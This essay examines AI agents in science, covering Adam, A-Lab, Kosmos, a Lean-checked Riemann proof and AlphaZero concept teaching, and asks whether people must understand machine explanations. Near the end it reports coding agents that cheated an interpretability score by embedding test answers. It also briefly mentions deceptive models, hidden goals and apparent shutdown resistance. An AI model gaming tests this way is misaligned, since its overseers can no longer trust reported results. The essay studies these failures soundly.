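Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and 12 with no earlier support passed at the 5% level. If all 20 had been false, about one would have passed by chance. The team then searched the literature and found strong evidence that six of the 20 were already established, which Adam's incomplete database had missed. Adam had also linked three genes to a single enzyme, so the team purified the protein that each gene makes and confirmed by hand, in the test tube, that it drives the reaction. This is better evidence than the growth curves, because a missing gene can slow a cell's growth for many reasons.

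Adam's job was much like labelling the components of a network, since removing a gene and watching the yeast grow corresponds to switching off a neuron and watching the output. But biologists had already listed the reactions, so Adam only had to match genes to them. They could also check a match with a method that did not depend on the robot. Nobody has a list of the jobs a neuron might do. The closest thing interpretability has to the test-tube experiment is Wang and colleagues' separate test of whether the Name Mover heads copy names, and few labels get a test like that.

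### A-Lab's new compounds

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that it made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Calculations had predicted that the compounds would be stable. Language models trained on published papers suggested recipes, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the product with X-rays. If a recipe failed, the system planned another.

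The regular layers of a crystal scatter X-rays most strongly at particular angles, so the X-ray measurement gives a pattern of peaks. Software compared each pattern with the one expected from the target compound and estimated how much of the powder was the target. An A-Lab attempt counted as a success if the estimate was more than half.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined all of A-Lab's claimed successes and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They found the automated fitting unreliable. Their most common objection was about disorder. A predicted compound may contain two metals, each with its own positions in the crystal, while in the real powder the two metals are scattered at random over the same positions. This disordered version may be a material that chemists already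 know. The two versions share their main peaks, but the ordered one usually has some weaker extra peaks. Software that tries only the ordered version can report a good match even when those extra peaks are missing. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two thirds of the claimed compounds were probably known materials of this disordered kind.

The A-Lab team replied that they had wanted to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and acknowledged that a person could have analysed the patterns better. The physical work held up better than the conclusions, because the critics objected mainly to the predictions and the analysis, and used A-Lab's own measurements to make their case.

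This analogy carries over well to interpretability. Haklay and colleagues' agent concluded that a head finds the person who is acting, from sentences that fit the repeated-name explanation equally well. In both cases the evidence fitted two hypotheses and the system had considered only one. People who had the rival explanation in mind were able to find the problem because the raw data were available. Reviewers could not do this with an agent that reports only its labels and scores.

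### Kosmos, by type of statement

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) separately assessed the reliability of an AI system's measurements and its conclusions. Kosmos, made by Edison Scientific, receives a dataset and a research objective from a scientist and works for up to 12 hours. It runs several data analyses and literature searches at once, adds summaries of the results to a shared record, and uses the record to choose its next tasks. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Its final reports cite either a paper or the notebook containing the analysis for every statement.

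Expert scientists checked 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited for them. The percentages and the total imply these counts:

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| From the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Synthesis was clearly the weakest type. The 57.9% is based on only 19 statements, so it has a sampling error of about 11 percentage points, but the 26-point gap between synthesis and the other two types combined is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Edison Scientific chose the three reports as representative, so the absolute figures may be somewhat too high.

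In one run, Kosmos analyzed its data accurately but drew a conclusion that went beyond them. It received data on the chemistry of mouse brains that had been cooled in a way that protects them from injury. Its estimates of the changes in the 15 most affected substances almost exactly matched those of the scientists who had collected the data. Like them, it concluded that the brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. But it also ruled out the possibility that the cells were making these building blocks from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data could not settle this, because the scientists had measured how much of each substance was present, not how fast the cells were making it.

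Kosmos's citations help readers check its claims, but they help least with synthesis statements. A reader can check a number by opening one notebook, but a synthesis statement may combine a notebook with several papers, and the combination can be wrong even when each source is right. Checking everything is not feasible, because Mitchener and colleagues estimate that one run does about four months of an expert's work, assuming 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis.

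### Two rejected papers

The two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* are the closest comparison to interpretability because both concerned the workings of AI models. One was about how a language model's personas are structured and can be controlled. The other was about how to detect that a model's input data have drifted from its training data, and the agent looked for signals inside the model.

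Both questions came from papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for computing. The agents did all the engineering and wrote a paper on each question. The researchers graded these papers as conference reviewers would and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

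Both sets of authors noted that the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own first approaches, but the agents had trouble deciding whether an idea had failed. They dropped their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours after testing them on small datasets, many of which were made up or picked by hand. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other agent tested six statistics, found that none worked, and concluded that the model's internals held no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors who graded the papers, called this "a huge leap".

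The agents also did not use feedback well. They had AI reviewers, and their own reviewing agent never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. They responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but did not change the design of their experiments. Each agent finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

The researchers found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results. The agents tended to abandon attractive claims when a test went against them, the opposite of the optimism Goodfire saw in its experimenter agents. So an agent can report its results honestly and still misjudge what they mean.

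The sample is only two questions, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways. Before the results came in, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents didn't. This suggests even people in the field underestimate how much of the experimental work they can hand over to agents.

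### The Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines

Mathematicians have delegated more than any of these fields. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for any number *s* greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of ½. If he was right, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be.

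On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was about 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The work took about six weeks, Techno-Science (2026) reports. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how they divided the work. Alpöge chose the problem and the direction. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov used a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers, and Alpöge replaced it with a long chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and, by Alpöge's account, "far outpaced" him near the end. Alpöge added that his description of Claude's parts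 came from a machine-written summary and might make no sense.

That admission mattered very little for this proof, though it would be a good reason to withhold belief in an interpretability result. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof, although nobody had read it. A person reading one line a second for 2,000 hours a year would need almost two and a half years to finish it.

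### Why a small checker is enough

Mathematicians had run into the limits of human review before. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved the Kepler conjecture, that no way of stacking spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, twelve referees spent four years on the proof and were only 99% certain it was right. Hales then had a computer check every step, a project he finished in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that it took about 20 years of human work. AI has since made this kind of work faster. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its system had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

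Lean has two layers. The outer one is large and complicated, and turns what a person or an AI has written into a long series of elementary steps. The inner one, the kernel, is a small program that checks each step against the rules of logic, regardless of who proposed it or why. Suppose a proof contains the step "every prime number above 2 is odd, and 7 is a prime number above 2, so 7 is odd". The kernel checks that the number in the second part meets the condition in the first, and that the proof has already established both parts. If an AI tries the same step with 8, the kernel rejects it because there is no proof that 8 is prime.

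A mistake in the outer layer can therefore make a proof fail, but it should not make a false proof pass. The kernel is the only code people have to trust, and it is small enough for experts to examine and for others to rewrite independently.

Delegation works so well here because the kernel almost never accepts a false proof. If agents produce a million proofs and 1,000 are correct, a test that passes 5% of the incorrect ones will accept about 50,000 false proofs. With a checker that passes no incorrect proofs, every accepted proof is correct, however careless the agents were.

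The kernel is still software, however, and in July Lean's developers fixed a bug that could make it accept a false theorem (Lean, 2026). According to the developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the bug came to light through an invalid "disproof" of a famous open problem that someone had produced with help from AI. A system that searches hard for anything the checker will accept may find bugs in the checker as well as genuine proofs.

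For that reason, volunteers ran the Riemann proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. They first exported it as plain data so that no malicious code in it could interfere with the checking. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that checking one machine with another is less circular than it sounds, because Claude is statistical and Lean's checker follows fixed rules. Several of the laboratories have language models review each other's work, and those models have much more in common with each other than Claude has with Lean's checker.

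### What people still had to check

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to confirm that the statement is the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* does not equal *c*^*n*. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, and a proof of its negation would be correct but would not settle Fermat's Last Theorem.

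The Riemann proof was unusually safe from this kind of error, because other people had written the statement before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they added the theory of the zeta function to Mathlib, Lean's main library, together with a formal statement of the hypothesis. In words, it is:

> For every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is ½.

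The definition uses *n* + 1 because the natural numbers start at 0, the same detail that causes the problem in the Fermat example. It makes an exception for 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Mathlib assigns it one, since every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined this definition, and two separate programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

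People also have to check what the proof assumes. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The organisation Axiom Math later announced, on 29 November, that it had extended the method to a wider family of functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the new proof compiles but relies on three extra axioms, which stand in for published theorems. Someone still has to check that the axioms match those theorems, because a proof from a misquoted theorem may establish nothing.

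Other statements are much harder to check than Riemann's. Xena reports that the formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. Of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, 290 came with Lean code, and in about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the Lean code proves only a corollary of the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could wrongly assume that the code proved the conjecture.

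### From 17.4 million lines to 76,000

The same kernel also makes it safe to hand over the rewriting of a proof. Volunteers tried to shorten Alpöge's code by deleting what the final theorems didn't use, but ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that they could remove only about 8%, and their shortened version never compiled. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines that is meant to be readable and one of about 76,000, less than half a per cent of the original. They expanded the definitions into one long flat argument, simplified it, and packed it up again. They also replaced some parts with new arguments.

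Claude wrote all the code and documentation for both versions, with direction and advice from people. According to the project's notes, no mathematician has read the whole proof. In most kinds of research, a rewrite this drastic by an AI would need a fresh review, but here it was enough to rerun the checkers, which found no errors. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, confirmed the result for the compact version a day later. Checking is also faster, since the compact version compiles in one or two hours on an ordinary machine with 12 processor cores, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented one.

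Progress on a written account has been slower. Rubinstein is preparing one with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. Techno-Science (2026) reports that the 22 November version is 265 pages long and that several intermediate results still lack a proof researchers can readily follow. Two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, also relied heavily on AI, and as of 30 November no independent person had reviewed either in full. Rubinstein's draft explains the core of the argument in 15 steps, but researchers are still some way from understanding the checked proof.

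The one claim in the release that misled people was in prose, which proof checkers do not examine. Alpöge had written that a machine-generated draft of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the figure. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he admitted on 23 November that it was a joke. Days later, ITHome was still using the figure to estimate how long a written version of the compact proof would be.

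### Explanations have no kernel

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so in principle people can prove formal claims about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved that very small networks trained to pick the largest number in a list reach a certain accuracy, and found that shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the mechanism. Such proofs are far harder for a language model. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 7 × 10^65 possible inputs of the same length as the 14-token sentence about John and Mary. Nobody can test them all, and a proof that avoided testing them would need a nearly complete description of how the network works, which is what interpretability is trying to find.

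The larger obstacle is stating the claim precisely. The Riemann hypothesis fits in a sentence because mathematicians had already agreed on what every term in it means. A claim like "this head copies names" has no agreed meaning until someone defines its terms, and "this model believes it is being tested" has no accepted definition to start from. If an agent wrote both the definitions and the proof, it could choose definitions that made the proof easy. People would then have to check the definitions, which is the check that matters most, without the machine's help.

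Even a proved theorem about a network might not explain it. A theorem that GPT-2 prefers "Mary" in 99% of a set of sentences would not show whether the model does so by detecting the repeated name. A network's labels are more like the comments in the readable version of the Riemann proof than like the proof itself. Lean ignores comments, so a comment that misdescribes a step doesn't stop the proof from compiling. Similarly, the network runs the same way whether its labels are right or wrong.

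Some parts of the arrangement carry over to interpretability. Alpöge and Claude could not adjust the target, because others had written it down first. Interpretability researchers could likewise fix the test of a hypothesis before any agent starts work, keep it short enough for outsiders to read, and run it with separately written programs. Causal scrubbing is the closest existing method.

But its result is a score, and somebody has to decide how much a shortfall matters. For example, the indirect-object circuit's 87% sounds nearly complete to anyone who doesn't know what the greedy search found.

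## Whether people understand a network that machines have explained

Mathematicians can be confident that the Riemann proof is correct although nobody has read all of it. Someone who reads an interpretability study by AI agents may be in a similar position, or a worse one. For example, researchers found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian because some training examples had translated prompts but untranslated replies. Someone who hears this from a colleague has learned something true, and someone who also knows that researchers searched the training data and found such examples has good reason to believe it. Someone who understands the explanation can use it to predict that the fault will also appear in other languages with untranslated replies, and that rewording the prompt won't fix it.

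A reader can have a true belief, a warrant for it, or a grasp of the explanation without having all three. A lucky guess is true but not warranted. The Riemann proof gives mathematicians a warranted belief but, so far, little grasp of why the theorem holds. People can also grasp an explanation that is partly false. For example, anyone can use the three-step procedure from the indirect-object study to predict most of GPT-2's answers, although the procedure fails when both names repeat.

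The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know every part of it that matters to its result. The same circuit may therefore be opaque to a reviewer and clear to the researcher who traced it, whereas the Riemann proof is opaque to everyone. In their case for trusting simulations, Durán and Formanek explain how a belief can be warranted despite opacity, but trusting a simulation doesn't give anyone an understanding of it.

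The philosophers of science Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks treat understanding as a skill. On their account, scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Excluding exact calculation matters for neural networks, because anyone with GPT-2's weights can predict all its answers by running it. A person who understands the indirect-object circuit should be able to say, without running the model, roughly what will happen when both names repeat.

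### Feeling that one understands

People often misjudge how well they understand something. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue that AI tools can make scientists believe they understand more than they do. They sort scientists' hopes for AI into four roles: the Oracle searches the literature and suggests hypotheses, the Surrogate produces data in place of people or experiments, the Quant analyses datasets too large for people to handle, and the Arbiter reviews the results. Automated interpretability already uses all four. Mechanist draws hypotheses from a database of papers (Oracle), a judge model scores labels in place of a human reader (Surrogate), labellers summarise activations (Quant), and critic agents review experiments (Arbiter).

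One danger is an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand a phenomenon in more detail than they do. Messeri and Crockett cite an experiment in which participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better themselves, without any basis. In other studies, people who searched the internet for explanations, or answered test questions with AI help, overestimated their knowledge. People can also mistake a model that predicts well for an explanation of what it predicts, and a high detection score could lead them to make this mistake about a label.

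Another danger is an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which researchers mistake the hypotheses their AI tools can test for all the hypotheses worth testing. When online studies became popular in the social sciences, questionnaires displaced measures of behaviour because they were easier to put online. Something similar happened on a small scale when Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent neglected its steering tool, which could not raise its score. Messeri and Crockett also describe an illusion of objectivity, in which scientists believe that an AI tool has no point of view, although it carries over the assumptions of its training data and developers.

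Messeri and Crockett argue from experiments on other topics, many of them with members of the public, and don't measure how often scientists fall for these illusions. They accept that the risk may be low when researchers use AI for work they could have done themselves. Still, the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study felt confident about their charts while missing most of the planted faults. Messeri and Crockett also argue that better AI cannot remove the illusions. This is convincing for explanatory depth, since a better explanation may only strengthen the feeling of understanding, but less so for exploratory breadth, because an agent that can both read a model's activations and steer it can test more kinds of hypothesis.

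### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

People can feel they understand a network when they don't, so researchers need a test that people can fail. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, ran one with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had earlier found many human chess concepts in the program's network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that human players lack.

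AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers compared the line of play that the search rated best with a weaker line. They then looked for a direction in the network's activations that scored higher along the better line at each step and used as few neurons as possible. Suppose the network had two neurons, with activations of (3, 1) and then (4, 2) along the better line, and (1, 1) and then (2, 2) along the weaker one. The direction (1, 0) would work, because only the first neuron's activation differs between the lines.

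The researchers kept a direction only if they could teach it to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero's network that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved much less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. They also required each direction to be novel, meaning that patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from grandmasters' games did. The teaching requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty requirement removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 in every 1,000.

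Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took the student's place. Each of them tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They next studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers split the puzzles between the two tests at random and never named or described a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

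| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, attacking a knight and provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance weakens the black king's shelter, so White can then give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for two pieces worth six. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's continuations, and two of four afterwards.

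Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because no set of whole-number changes that fits these results has a standard error below about 0.3 across 13 concepts. Even with a standard error of 0.3, the gain would be more than two and a half standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

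It is harder to tell what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the continuations may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves, though they think this less likely in players who search for such moves all the time. Training the student network on random positions had ruled out a similar explanation for its progress, but the study had no such control for the grandmasters. If some of them had studied AlphaZero's continuations for unrelated puzzles and improved just as much, the concepts would not explain the improvement. Four people are also too few to show whether ordinary strong players could learn the same things, and the researchers call the study a proof of concept.

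The grandmasters were in the opposite position to readers of the Riemann proof, because they became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves in new positions but were given no statement to believe. The researchers could describe the concepts only loosely, one of them as manoeuvres that span the board. Concepts may become harder to put into words as networks improve. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which drive its play.

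The same test would work for language models, and the missing control would be easy to add. Researchers could ask people to predict GPT-2's answers to a set of sentences, give them an agent's explanation of the circuit, and then ask for predictions on new sentences, including kinds the explanation doesn't cover. A control group would study examples of GPT-2's answers without the explanation. If both groups improved equally, the explanation would have helped no more than the examples alone.

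### The model as teacher

Grandmasters could learn from bare examples because they know chess so well, but most people would need to ask questions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the target model do the teaching, without a separate interpretability agent. Over a long conversation, the model keeps track of what the person knows and where they are confused, and offers explanations without waiting for the right question. The person gradually learns how the model behaves.

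Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It would work out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play, then set puzzles just beyond the player's ability and answer questions about them. In another imagined example, researchers disable connections inside a model while it explains what has changed, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during an operation. They suggest that a deceptive model would struggle to keep its explanations consistent with the changes researchers were making to it.

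The method depends on a cooperative model, so the paper suggests that inspecting the network directly may be better for high-stakes work such as auditing for hidden goals. It also acknowledges that models have little insight into why they behave as they do. This weakens the surgical idea, because an honest model that was wrong about itself would contradict the evidence just as a lying one would. It is a position paper with no experiments. Claude Mythos 5's inconsistent answers about its security incident show how unreliable a model's account of itself can be.

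A patient, fluent teacher could also efficiently produce an illusion of explanatory depth. Kim and colleagues propose a test that guards against this. After the conversation, the person predicts what the target will do on new inputs, such as whether it will refuse a request or rate an answer highly, and researchers compare the predictions with what it does. A persuasive but wrong lesson would therefore earn a low score. Where predictions can't be checked this way, the researchers would measure whether the person gets better at a task, for example whether a chess player's rating rises.

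Such experiments are expensive and hard to repeat, because each person asks different questions and so receives a different explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-in students during development, but want the final test to involve real people.

### Explanations written for agents

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, leave out the human student. They argue that AI agents will soon do most data analysis and need tools whose output agents can read. Their tools are regression models, which predict a number from a table of data, not methods for looking inside language models. But their way of measuring interpretability could apply to any explanation.

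The method starts with a fitted model that prints a description of itself, such as *y* = 2.98*x*₀ + 1.97*x*₁ + 0.03*x*₂ + 0.01. A language model reads only this text and answers questions about the fitted model, such as what it predicts when *x*₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0 (5.97), which input matters most, or which input value would produce a given output. The share of correct answers is the interpretability score. A coding agent then repeatedly rewrites the regression model to raise both this score and the model's predictive accuracy.

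Over nine runs, the agents produced 467 new models. One of the best predicted almost as accurately as the strongest existing model and scored 0.71 on interpretability, compared with 0.17 for the existing model. When Singh and colleagues gave the new tools to four data-analysis agents, a language model rated their analyses 8% to 73% higher, and the weakest agents improved the most.

Some of the coding agents cheated by printing the answers to the test questions in the model's description. Their models did much worse on 157 questions that the agents had not seen. One of the honest designs has a less obvious problem. It prints a simple slope for each input but makes its predictions with a more complicated calculation. Suppose that risk rises with age until 40 and then stays level. A single slope would give a reader roughly the right idea about the average person but mislead them about everyone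 over 40. The reader would still pass any test that had no questions about people over 40.

Singh and colleagues tested understanding in much the same way as Schut and colleagues, by checking whether the reader could predict new cases. A language model can therefore pass the test without any person following the explanation, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their score may not show whether people can read the descriptions. The equation above is easy for anyone who remembers school algebra, but the method does not reward keeping it easy to read.

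### Whether reliable verdicts are enough

Some would say that safety doesn't require people to understand the network. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it acts, because they had good evidence of what it did. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the model has a dangerous fault and how often the audit is wrong. If agents can tell it both, asking executives or regulators to understand the mechanism only adds delay, and their partial understanding might lead them to overrule agents whose judgment is better. Human review isn't a safe alternative either, because reviewers miss many errors.

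An audit's measured reliability covers only the faults its designers thought to test. Suppose a system catches 95% of faults of the kinds that researchers planted and none of any other kind. If 60% of the faults in real models are of the planted kinds, the system catches 57% of all faults in those models, but its measured reliability remains 95%. People who want readers to understand explanations argue that somebody has to notice when the question was wrong. For example, a perfectly reliable system would have answered yes if asked whether Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown, but it would have been more useful to ask whether Gemini's instructions were clear.

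This example supports the case for human understanding less than it first appears to. Google DeepMind's researchers found the better question just by reading what Gemini wrote, so they needed familiarity with the case, which a reader could get from good transcripts. An agent might also notice a badly chosen question, since a machine's hints led researchers to the cause of the Russian replies. Messeri and Crockett would reply that agents trained on much the same text are likely to share the same gaps. That is plausible, but nobody has measured whether people who understand an explanation notice wrong questions more often than people who know only the verdict.

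An experiment could measure whether understanding a model's mechanism helps people notice when an audit is based on the wrong question. Researchers would prepare a set of audits, some based on a question that misses the model's real fault. One group of reviewers would receive the verdicts and the raw transcripts. The other would also receive an explanation of the mechanism, and would have to pass a prediction test on it before starting. Both groups would have equal time, and the researchers would count how often each group objected to the question. With 100 faulty audits per group, a clear difference would be 40% objections from the group with the explanation and 20% from the other. Those who think verdicts are enough should accept that result as evidence against their view. If the groups did equally well, those who want people to understand the mechanism would lose their main safety argument.

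Defenders of verdicts should accept a second test, in which outsiders plant kinds of faults that the system's designers have never seen. If the system still caught nearly all of them, it would be reliable even on faults its designers had not imagined, and a human reader would have much less to add.

Neither result would resolve the question for Kim and colleagues, who value human understanding for its own sake as well as for its uses. They worry that people, especially those without technical training, will fall further behind the systems they live with, and even a perfectly reliable auditor would not prevent that.
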